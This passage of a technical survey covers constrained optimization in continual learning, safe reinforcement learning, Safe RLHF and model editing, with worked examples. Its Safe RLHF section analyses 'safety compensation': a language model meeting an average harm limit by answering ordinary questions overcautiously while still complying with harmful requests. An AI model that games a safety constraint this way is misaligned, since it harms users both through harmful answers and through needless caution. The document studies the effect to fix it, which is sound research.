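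If no parameter setting can satisfy all the limits, the multipliers can grow without bound. The developer can at least tell from this growth that the tasks conflict, whereas a projector with no directions left for updates gives no such sign.

### Larger models

Elenter and colleagues described constrained continual learning for large language models as mostly unexplored, and all the comparisons with replay above involve much smaller networks. Recent work on larger models has used null-space projection, which takes less memory than storing full gradients. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies it while a model that handles images and text learns a series of instruction-following tasks. The projection protects directions that hold 99% of the squared length of layer inputs from earlier tasks. The remaining 1% is not negligible, because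 an input with 1% of its squared length in the unprotected directions has a component there that is 10% as long as the whole input.

*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses no old data. It applies the singular value decomposition to the model's weights, restricts each new update to directions in which the weights are small, merges the update into the model and repeats the process for the next task. This suits developers who have a model but not its training data. However, old inputs can still have large components in the directions where the weights are small. If a layer has weights (5, 0) and an old input is (1, 1), adding 1 to the second weight changes the old output from 5 to 6. The method therefore assumes that old inputs have only small components in those directions, which a developer cannot check without some of the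 old data.

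## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning

Continual-learning methods protect a model's outputs on a fixed set of already collected inputs. A reinforcement learning agent has no such set, because each new policy changes the data on which its cost depends.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. The problem is to find a policy π that solves

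maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe area, and γ = 0.99. A robot that never left the area would have a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A limit of 5 therefore lets it spend about 5% of its time there, with early steps counting most.

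Old data can mislead. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork and turns right with probability 0.1. On the right is a busy crossing, which the robot enters without stopping with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. The left path is safe, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the true expected cost becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

With data from the old policy, a developer can estimate the effect of each change separately. Turning right more often adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the expected cost. Crossing carelessly more often adds another 0.08, because only one old run in ten reached the crossing. Adding these to the old policy's cost of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.17, but the true cost is 0.81. The estimate leaves out 0.64 because it doesn't account for the new policy both reaching the crossing more often and behaving worse there. The error is small when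 the changes are small. If both probabilities rise only to 0.15, the estimate is 0.02 and the true cost is 0.0225.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, uses this kind of estimate. It relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s before returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The new policy π must satisfy

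J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where the states come from runs of the current policy π_k and the actions from π. The trust region described earlier, here an average KL divergence of at most δ between the two policies, keeps the estimate roughly right.

For a neural network, CPO replaces these conditions with simpler ones near the current parameters. Let g be the gradient of the reward, a the gradient of the cost, F the Fisher matrix, and v = J_C(π_k) − d the current violation, which is negative if there is slack. The parameter change Δ then solves

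maximize ⟨g, Δ⟩, subject to v + ⟨a, Δ⟩ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ.

CPO computes the multipliers for this small problem from scratch at every update. It then shortens the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy the original conditions. If no step within the trust region can remove a constraint violation, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.

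Achiam and colleagues prove that, if an update solves the problem before these simplifications, the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The number ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no useful limit. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces the excess to about 14, and it falls further if ε shrinks along with the step. However, a developer usually cannot measure ε, because it is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited.

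The experiments are stronger evidence for CPO than the bound is. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the updates could increase it. On the same task, a fixed penalty coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

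CPO still slightly exceeded its constraint limit because of its approximations. Achiam and colleagues almost removed this error by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin.

### Taking the reward step first

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two steps. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best reward step within the trust region and ignores the cost. It then projects the result onto the linearized constraint. If s is the reward step, the full change is

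Δ = s − max(0, (v + ⟨a, s⟩)/(aᵀL⁻¹a)) L⁻¹a.

Setting L to the identity matrix gives the L² projection, which is the nearest point in ordinary distance. Setting L = F gives approximately the nearest policy in KL divergence. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest alternating projections when there are several constraints.

A two-parameter example illustrates the difference from CPO. Let F be the identity and δ = 0.005, so the trust region is a disc of radius 0.1. Let the reward gradient be (1, 1) and the cost gradient (1, 0).

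| Current policy | CPO's step | PCPO's step |
|---|---|---|
| Slack of 0.05 | (0.05, 0.087) | (0.05, 0.071) |
| Violation of 0.2 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.071) |

When the constraint has slack, CPO gains slightly more reward because it uses the whole trust region. When the policy violates the limit, CPO's recovery step removes half of the violation and gains nothing in the second parameter. PCPO removes all of the violation, according to the linear estimate, and still makes progress on the reward. However, its step is 0.21 long, about twice the radius within which the estimates were meant to be reliable.

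If the current policy satisfies the limit, KL projection has the same bound as CPO, because projecting onto a convex set that contains the current policy does not move the result further from that policy. If the current policy violates the limit, δ in the bound becomes δ + v²/(2aᵀF⁻¹a). In the example, this term increases from 0.005 to 0.025, which makes the bound on the excess about 2.2 times as large for the same ε.

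Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on four tasks, with five runs for each setting. In the circle and gathering tasks, the agent was either a simple moving point or a four-legged robot. In the other two, it controlled traffic lights, which could stay red for at most 7 seconds, or a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could not slow human drivers for more than 10 seconds. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO violated the constraints less than a third as much as earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. For the same improvement in reward, the moving point accumulated 66 times less violation with PCPO than with CPO in the circle task and 15 times less in the gathering task. The reduction was 85% for the traffic lights and about fivefold for the vehicles.

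L² projection satisfied the constraints more reliably than KL projection, but its reward fluctuated. KL projection improved the reward more steadily, but a poor estimate of the Fisher matrix could point the cost correction in a bad direction.

### CUP and a less favourable comparison

Both methods replace curved functions with linear or quadratic approximations and need products with the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which take a lot of computation for large networks. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. Their method, CUP, also improves the reward first and then projects, but does each step with ordinary gradient descent. For the projection, it minimizes the KL divergence from the improved policy while a multiplier enforces the cost limit.

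The experiments compared CUP with earlier methods on five simulated robot tasks, using ten random seeds. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost. The fourth column shows Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a multiplier for the cost.

| Task (cost limit) | CPO | PCPO | PPO with multiplier | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,030 / 121 | 91 / 175 | 1,012 / 112 | 1,744 / 99 |
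| Hopper (83) | 876 / 77 | 215 / 37 | 1,010 / 83.3 | 2,026 / 80 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 19 / 42 | 38 / 74 | 36 / 55 | 33 / 23 |
| Humanoid (20) | 327 / 26 | 962 / 49 | 322 / 23 | 1,067 / 19.9 |
| Humanoid circle (50) | 238 / 44 | 525 / 51 | 243 / 41 | 769 / 48 |

PCPO exceeded the limit in four of the five tasks, in three of them by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier results. The tasks and settings differed between the two papers, and in each paper the newest method did best in tests run by its own developers, so neither ranking is reliable. CUP stayed within every limit on average, but its cost in the humanoid task averaged 19.91 and varied by about 0.36, so some runs probably exceeded the limit of 20.

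CUP's theoretical guarantee is no tighter than CPO's. CUP's bound on the constraint violation grows with the number of states when its averaging parameter is strictly between 0 and 1. The robots in these tests have infinitely many states because their positions and speeds are continuous.

### Zero duality gap

Lagrangian methods skip the projection and use the multiplier updates described earlier to maximize the reward minus λ times the cost. For nonconvex problems this can fail for every λ, as in the earlier example of minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The constrained minimum is 0.866, but the best lower bound from any multiplier is 0.5. The difference, 0.366, is called the duality gap.

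Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

The proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so the set of achievable shares is convex and the problem becomes a linear program. Randomizing would also close the gap in the cosine example. Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average cosine and an average sine of 0.5 each, although x = π/2 alone violates the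 constraint.

A neural network can represent only some policies, which reintroduces a small duality gap. If the network can approximate every policy to within ε in each state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks used in practice are less flexible, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive because the transition probabilities are uncertain.

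### Why one policy from training may not be safe

Even when the duality gap is zero, so that the right multiplier gives the right optimal value, training with that multiplier may not find the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

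No pair of multipliers leads training to this policy. If both are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two sites. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are 1, every policy scores the same, so training does not favor this one.

During training, the multipliers rise and fall and the policy switches between these extremes. Each policy violates at least one requirement, but their average over time satisfies both. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the multipliers keep changing while the agent runs, its average behaviour satisfies the constraints and comes close to the best reward. They therefore train a policy that also takes the current multipliers as input, and keep updating them after deployment. In a larger version with four regions, all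 100 test runs met the requirements.

An average guarantee works for a patrol schedule, where a late visit can make up for a missed one. It is less suitable for preventing harm, because a safe day does not undo an accident the day before. A developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy does not get even that guarantee, unless the policy is the only optimal one for its multipliers.

### Staying safe at every update

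Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, try to keep every intermediate policy safe. They start with a backup controller that is known to be safe but performs poorly, and add a neural network whose output is initially zero, so the combined policy is safe before training begins. A developer can measure the policy's safety by running it, without needing a formula or gradient for the safety measures.

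The method keeps a list of recent parameter changes and the safety measured after each. It looks for the combination of these changes that is closest to the ordinary training update and that it can show to be safe. Suppose there is one measure, which is safe when it is at most 0. Its current value is q, and it would be q₁ after a training update of length 1. The method takes a fraction ξ of the update, between 0 and 1, such that

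(1 − ξ)q + ξq₁ + (ℓ/2)(ξ² + ξ) ≤ 0.

The first two terms are a straight-line estimate. The last term allows for curvature, and ℓ is an upper limit on how sharply the measure can curve near the current parameters.

The safety argument is by induction. If the current policy is safe, ξ = 0 satisfies the inequality, so the projection always has a solution. If ℓ is large enough, any solution gives another safe policy, and the same reasoning applies to the next update. Nobody knows the right ℓ for a neural network, so the program estimates it from recent updates and tests the proposed policy. If the test fails, the program raises ℓ and tries again. In practice, this guarantees only that each accepted policy passed the chosen test runs, and it can still be unsafe in other situations.

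The method is conservative. If q = −0.1 and q₁ = 0.2, a straight line between them would permit a third of the update. The method permits 24% with ℓ = 0.2 and only 7% with ℓ = 2. It also only recombines changes it has already tried, so it can stop when an untried direction would be both safe and useful. Cao, Borrelli and Joa call this conservatism a main limitation.

The method also has to measure the safety of each training update before projecting it, which means running a policy that may be unsafe. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real machine it could cause the harm that the constraints are meant to prevent.

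The two experiments were small. In one, a network had to fit a wavy curve without its output exceeding 1.4 in magnitude, and it stayed within the limit at all 64 points checked. In the other, a controller imitated a deliberately harmful expert. It moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still stabilize the system from the states that the backup controller could handle.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. A separate reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then trains to raise its score. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model, which learns from judgements about harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns to give the more harmful of two answers a higher score, and also to give harmful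 answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. With r for reward, c for cost, x for a prompt and y for an answer, the problem is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL, subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the solution method as PPO with a multiplier that changes during training. *Safe RLHF* estimates the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, so this estimate follows changes in the cost with a slight delay. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive.

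Two difficulties from robotics are milder here. In single-turn training the developer supplies the prompts, so a new policy changes only the answers. The KL term also removes ties like those in the patrol example, because each value of the multiplier λ has exactly one best distribution over answers. That distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^((r − λc)/β), though a network may not reach it.

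Using a learned estimate of the cost creates a new difficulty. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an open language model, and found lower costs on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. But a cost model assigned those scores, and training had optimized the language model to lower this kind of score, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

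A limit on average cost allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Because safe answers have negative costs, a model can meet the limit by making harmless answers more cautious, without changing its harmful answers.

Constrained training may even favour this solution. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, the limit on average cost is 0, and the KL term is negligible.

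| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Comply | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful request | Refuse | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary question | Plain answer | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary question | Very cautious answer | 0.5 | −3 |

Complying with the harmful request and answering the ordinary question plainly gives an average cost of 0.5, which is too high. Refusing the harmful request loses 0.75 units of reward for each unit of cost it saves, while caution on the ordinary question loses only 0.25. The best policy is therefore to comply with the harmful request every time and to be very cautious on half of the ordinary questions, which gives an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 1.875. Refusing the harmful request and answering the ordinary question plainly would give an average reward of only 0.5. Because a single multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of cost to every prompt,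 the policy can keep giving harmful answers where the reward model scores them highest.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* instead requires each prompt–answer pair to have a cost of at most 0, and penalizes only positive costs. In the example, the model would have to refuse the harmful request. In the paper's experiments, models that already satisfied the average limit still often gave unsafe answers, and further training under that limit did not make them safer. This is expected, since a multiplier falls when its constraint is slack. Training under the per-prompt limit reduced the number of unsafe answers.

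The stricter limit has its own problem with multipliers. The average of max(0, c) can never be below 0, so no policy can be strictly below a limit of 0, and Slater's condition fails. For the same reason, an ordinary multiplier for this constraint can rise but never fall. A small positive tolerance avoids this but again allows some harmful answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes later methods that change the constraint in other ways. HC-RLHF requires the safety condition to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. But if a method pools costs over all prompts, the cost for one prompt can rise while the cost for another falls, leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the reverse problem of keeping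 general abilities while training for safety.

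## Preserving knowledge while editing a model's facts

Model editing is a fairer test of null-space projection than reinforcement learning is. The developer can list the protected facts in advance, and an edit doesn't change the list. Several editing methods also compute the weight change with a formula, so anyone can check how the projector affects the result.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

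Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The input matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the model's current state into a vector k. The output matrix W turns k into v = Wk, which the block adds to the state. Editing methods treat the block as a memory in which k is a key and v is the stored value. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the key encodes the subject and relation, and the value helps produce "Paris".

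To change the answer to "Berlin", the editor runs gradient descent to find a value v₁ that produces that answer. The weight change Δ must then satisfy (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁, where k₁ is the key for the Eiffel Tower, usually read at the last token of the subject.

This picture is a simplification. Experiments that trace how a model recalls a fact find that a few middle layers matter most. However, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the layer an editor changes is not necessarily the one where the model stores the fact.

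### ROME and MEMIT

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022 for editing one fact at a time. Among all the weight changes that produce the new value, ROME chooses the one that disturbs other keys least on average. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over a large body of text, and let r = v₁ − Wk₁ be the change needed in the value. For each row δ of Δ, with matching entry ρ of r, the problem is to minimize δCδᵀ subject to δk₁ = ρ. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero makes δ a multiple of k₁ᵀC⁻¹, and the constraint determines which multiple. Together the rows give

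Δ = r k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

This turns the usual template around, because the new fact is the constraint and preservation is the objective.

By the same formula, the edit changes the value of any other key k₂ by αr, where α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁). A developer wants α near 0 for unrelated facts and near 1 for the same fact worded differently, but α depends only on the geometry of the keys. Verma and colleagues measured α for English edits to Llama-3.1-8B. For the same facts in German, α reached about 0.4 in the best layer, while in Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

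MEMIT, published in 2023, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of K₁ be the new facts' keys, V₁ their target values and R = V₁ − WK₁. With preserved keys K₀, MEMIT minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Setting the gradient to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

The second term of the objective is a fixed penalty, so a larger λ protects old facts better but makes the model store the new ones less exactly.

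### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit drops this penalty and instead multiplies the edit by the null-space projector P described earlier. For a long series of edits, Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the keys K_p of facts edited earlier, and a penalty on the size of the edit. The objective becomes

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + β‖ΔP‖²,

with β = 1 in their derivation. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + K_pK_pᵀP + βI)⁻¹.

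Unlike MEMIT's formula, this one includes P and has βI in place of λK₀K₀ᵀ. The βI term penalizes movement equally in every direction, which statisticians call ridge regularization.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. Efficacy, the share of edits for which the new answer became more probable than the old one, was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Specificity is the share of questions about similar, unedited subjects for which the correct answer remains more probable than the edited one. AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. The guarantee for listed facts evidently left many facts about similar subjects unprotected.

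### A two-dimensional edit

Suppose W has a single row, (1, 0), and the preserved keys are (2, 0.05) and (2, −0.05), so both preserved outputs are 2. A new fact has key (1, 1). Its output is currently 1 and should be 3. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has 8 and 0.005 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

With AlphaEdit's cut-off of 0.01, P keeps only the second coordinate. For an edit (0, δ), the objective with β = 1 is (δ − 2)² + δ², which is smallest at δ = 1. The other rows of the table follow from the formulas above.

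| Method | Weight change | New fact's output (target 3) | Largest change in a preserved output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest exact edit, no preservation | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.05 |
| ROME | (0.001, 1.999) | 3 | 0.10 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.001, 1.989) | 2.99 | 0.10 |
| MEMIT, λ = 100 | (0.001, 1.333) | 2.33 | 0.07 |
| AlphaEdit, cut-off 0.01, β = 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.05 |
| AlphaEdit, cut-off 0.01, β near 0 | (0, 2) | 3 | 0.10 |
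| AlphaEdit, cut-off above 8, β = 1 | (0.667, 0.667) | 2.33 | 1.37 |
| AlphaEdit, exact null space | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

With β near 0, AlphaEdit does no better here than ROME or MEMIT with λ = 1. Setting β = 1 halves the leakage, but only by halving the edit. Projecting onto an exact null space would prevent both the leakage and the edit, since no nonzero weight change leaves both preserved outputs unchanged.

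### Leakage that accumulates

As in the example, K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank in real models, according to work by Gupta and colleagues cited in *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026). When it does, it has no zero eigenvalues, and its null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit can edit such models only because of its cut-off, which Liu and colleagues give as 0.02 and Fang and colleagues as 0.01.

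Liu and colleagues measured leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ contains the original preserved values and Δ is the sum of all the edits so far. Leakage grew steadily over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, and AlphaEdit often leaked more than MEMIT, which has no projector but penalizes changes to the preserved values.

The bound given earlier limits the leak from an edit of size 1 to 0.1 when the cut-off is 0.01. After 2,000 such edits, the total leak is at most about 4.5 if the edits are all perpendicular to one another, and at most 200 if they all point the same way.

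This explains why the penalty on earlier edits' keys, K_p, also protects a model's general abilities. It steers each new edit away from directions that earlier edits used, which reduces the total weight change. Liu and colleagues prove this reduction for cases where no two edits change the weights in opposing directions. In one test on LLaMA3-8B, efficacy was 95.6% after 2,000 edits with the penalty. Without it, efficacy was zero and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 10%.

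The penalty works only when the edits have distinct keys. When the editor took each edit's key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", 2,000 edits ruined the model even with the penalty.

BetaEdit keeps the truncated projector but restores MEMIT's penalty on K₀. It also recomputes the projector about every 1,000 edits to include the facts edited since the last update. Liu and colleagues tested it on 10,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable one. On LLaMA3-8B, BetaEdit reached 73.2%, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored zero. Removing either of BetaEdit's additions also reduced its score to zero.

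The ranking of the older methods depended on the model. After 5,000 edits on LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT scored 87.1% and AlphaEdit scored zero, but on GPT-J, an older model, AlphaEdit scored 95.9% and MEMIT 74.5%. BetaEdit also did not preserve everything, as its specificity on LLaMA3-8B, under the same strict scoring, fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over the 10,000 edits.

### What the projector contributes

Leakage would matter less if the projector at least blocked most of the harmful movement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, inspected AlphaEdit's default projector for Llama-3-8B and found it almost equal to the identity matrix. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cut-off, in a layer whose keys have 14,336 entries. When P is the identity, AlphaEdit's formula becomes

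Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + βI)⁻¹,

which does not contain K₀ at all.

Yang and colleagues then switched the projector off and kept β the same. Over most of the range of β, this hardly changed efficacy, specificity or success on paraphrased questions. Setting β too low had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. From 0.001 upwards, their size stayed bounded. Varying β from 0.001 to 1 moved the average of the three scores by only 0.8 points on Llama, 0.4 on Olmo and 1.6 on Qwen.

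Lowering the cut-off makes the projector remove more directions. In these experiments, this improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and success on paraphrases. The directions that carry old facts also carry part of the new keys, so removing them weakens the edit.

The scale of the cut-off may explain part of the problem. Fang and colleagues write K₀K₀ᵀ as a sum over about 100,000 keys, whereas ROME's matrix C is an average. Applying the cut-off of 0.01 to an average is equivalent to applying a cut-off of 1,000 to the sum, so an edit of size 1 could leak up to about 32 instead of 0.1.

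FisherEdit drops the projector and replaces the ridge term with λΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ², where Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal Fisher entry for each weight. This is the penalty used in EWC, but here the minimum has a formula. If D is the diagonal matrix of Fisher entries for one row of W, and e is the matching row of R, the change in that row is

δ = eK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λD)⁻¹.

Estimating F from 1,000 MMLU questions took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours to prepare AlphaEdit's projector.

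After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit averaged 88.8% across the three scores and AlphaEdit averaged 87.7%. The gap was similar in three more runs with shuffled edits, but nearly all of it came from paraphrased questions. Average specificity was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit, so these runs provide little evidence that the Fisher weights protect neighbouring facts better.

### Longer runs and newer models

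In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran AlphaEdit with its official code and confirmed its efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores at 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits. General abilities stayed stable up to 3,000 edits, the longest run in the original paper, but many of LLaMA3-8B's declined after about 5,000.

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
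|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Efficacy compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge could score about 50% by chance. A score near 50% therefore does not mean that the model kept half of its edits. At 5,000 edits, specificity was also close to 50% in all four models, which suggests a general breakdown. The later recoveries are puzzling, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

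They also tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. LLaMA3-8B kept its score until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The other three models started with lower scores and changed less. Because the test combines both kinds of request into one score, the drop could mean more compliance with harmful requests, more refusals of harmless ones, or both. Over the same period, LLaMA3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, so the XSTest drop was probably part of a wider collapse. A developer who edits only facts can still damage a model's safety behaviour, and testing LLaMA3-8B at 3,000 edits would not have revealed the problem.

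Editing worked poorly from the start on two newer models. On Gemma-2-2B, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this is because Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block, so a weight change no longer adds the intended value to the model's state. On Phi-3, the edits had almost no effect, but the unedited model's answers had already looked nearly random in the same test, so the setup may be the cause.

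Even at 2,000 edits, edited models often generated incoherent text, although their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Unedited models also generated incoherent text because of a fault in the generation code, but correcting the fault didn't fix the edited models' output.

AlphaEdit's projector is fixed, so its free subspace never shrinks. This counts against Suresh and Hariharan's suggestion that the decline around 5,000 edits may come from the null space filling up. The penalty for disturbing earlier edits does grow, however. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured ‖PK_p‖, the size of the earlier edits' keys inside the free subspace, and found that it kept growing, so new edits must compromise more and more with old ones.

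EvoEdit instead updates the projector after each batch of edits. It finds perpendicular unit vectors Q that span the part of the latest keys still inside the free subspace, and replaces P with P − QQᵀ. If Q includes every such direction, later edits cannot affect the edited facts. In practice EvoEdit discards directions with small singular values, and Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. They report better retention than earlier methods at up to 10,000 edits. Like GPM, the exact version would eventually run out of free directions, since 10,000 keys could occupy most of a 14,336-dimensional space.

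### CrispEdit

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, BetaEdit and EvoEdit all protect the output of a layer. CrispEdit, like FisherEdit, instead aims to protect the model's final predictions, since later layers may ignore some changes to a layer's output. Ikram and colleagues start from the constraint described earlier, which keeps the change in loss on a reference dataset within a tolerance ε. For a small parameter change Δθ, the change in loss is approximately

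⟨g, Δθ⟩ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum of the loss, g is zero and only the quadratic term remains. Developers rarely train language models that far, so g cannot be ignored.

To remove the linear term, Ikram and colleagues measure the change with a Bregman divergence. If the model's output on an example moves from b to a, and ℓ is the loss, the divergence is

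D(a, b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − ⟨∇ℓ(b), a − b⟩.

For squared error, ℓ(a) = ½(a − y)², the divergence D simplifies to ½(a − b)², which does not depend on the correct answer y. If y = 3 and the output moves from 2 to 2.5, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but D rises from 0 to 0.125. For a language model trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, D equals the KL divergence between the old and new answer probabilities. The constraint therefore preserves the model's existing answers, including its mistakes.

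For a small parameter change Δθ, the average of D over the dataset is about ½ΔθᵀGΔθ. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average of JᵀMJ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters and M is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. In these models, G equals the Fisher matrix. The approximation does not require the model to be at a minimum.

G is far too large to store. One feed-forward output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its block of G would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which approximates the block with two smaller matrices. One is the average of kkᵀ for the layer's inputs, much as in ROME, and the other is the corresponding average for gradients at the layer's output. Together they have about 220 million entries.

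Each direction for a weight change pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its estimated curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. At every training step CrispEdit:

1. rotates the gradient of the edit loss so that each entry corresponds to one such pair,
2. sets the entries with high curvature to zero, and
3. rotates the result back and uses it to update the weights.

For example, suppose the input eigenvalues are 8 and 0.005, the output eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0001, and the cut-off is 0.01. The four products are 8, 0.005, 0.0008 and 0.0000005, so CrispEdit blocks only the pair whose product is 8. AlphaEdit uses only the input eigenvalues, so it blocks both pairs with input eigenvalue 8, although the one whose product is 0.0008 barely affects the model's predictions.

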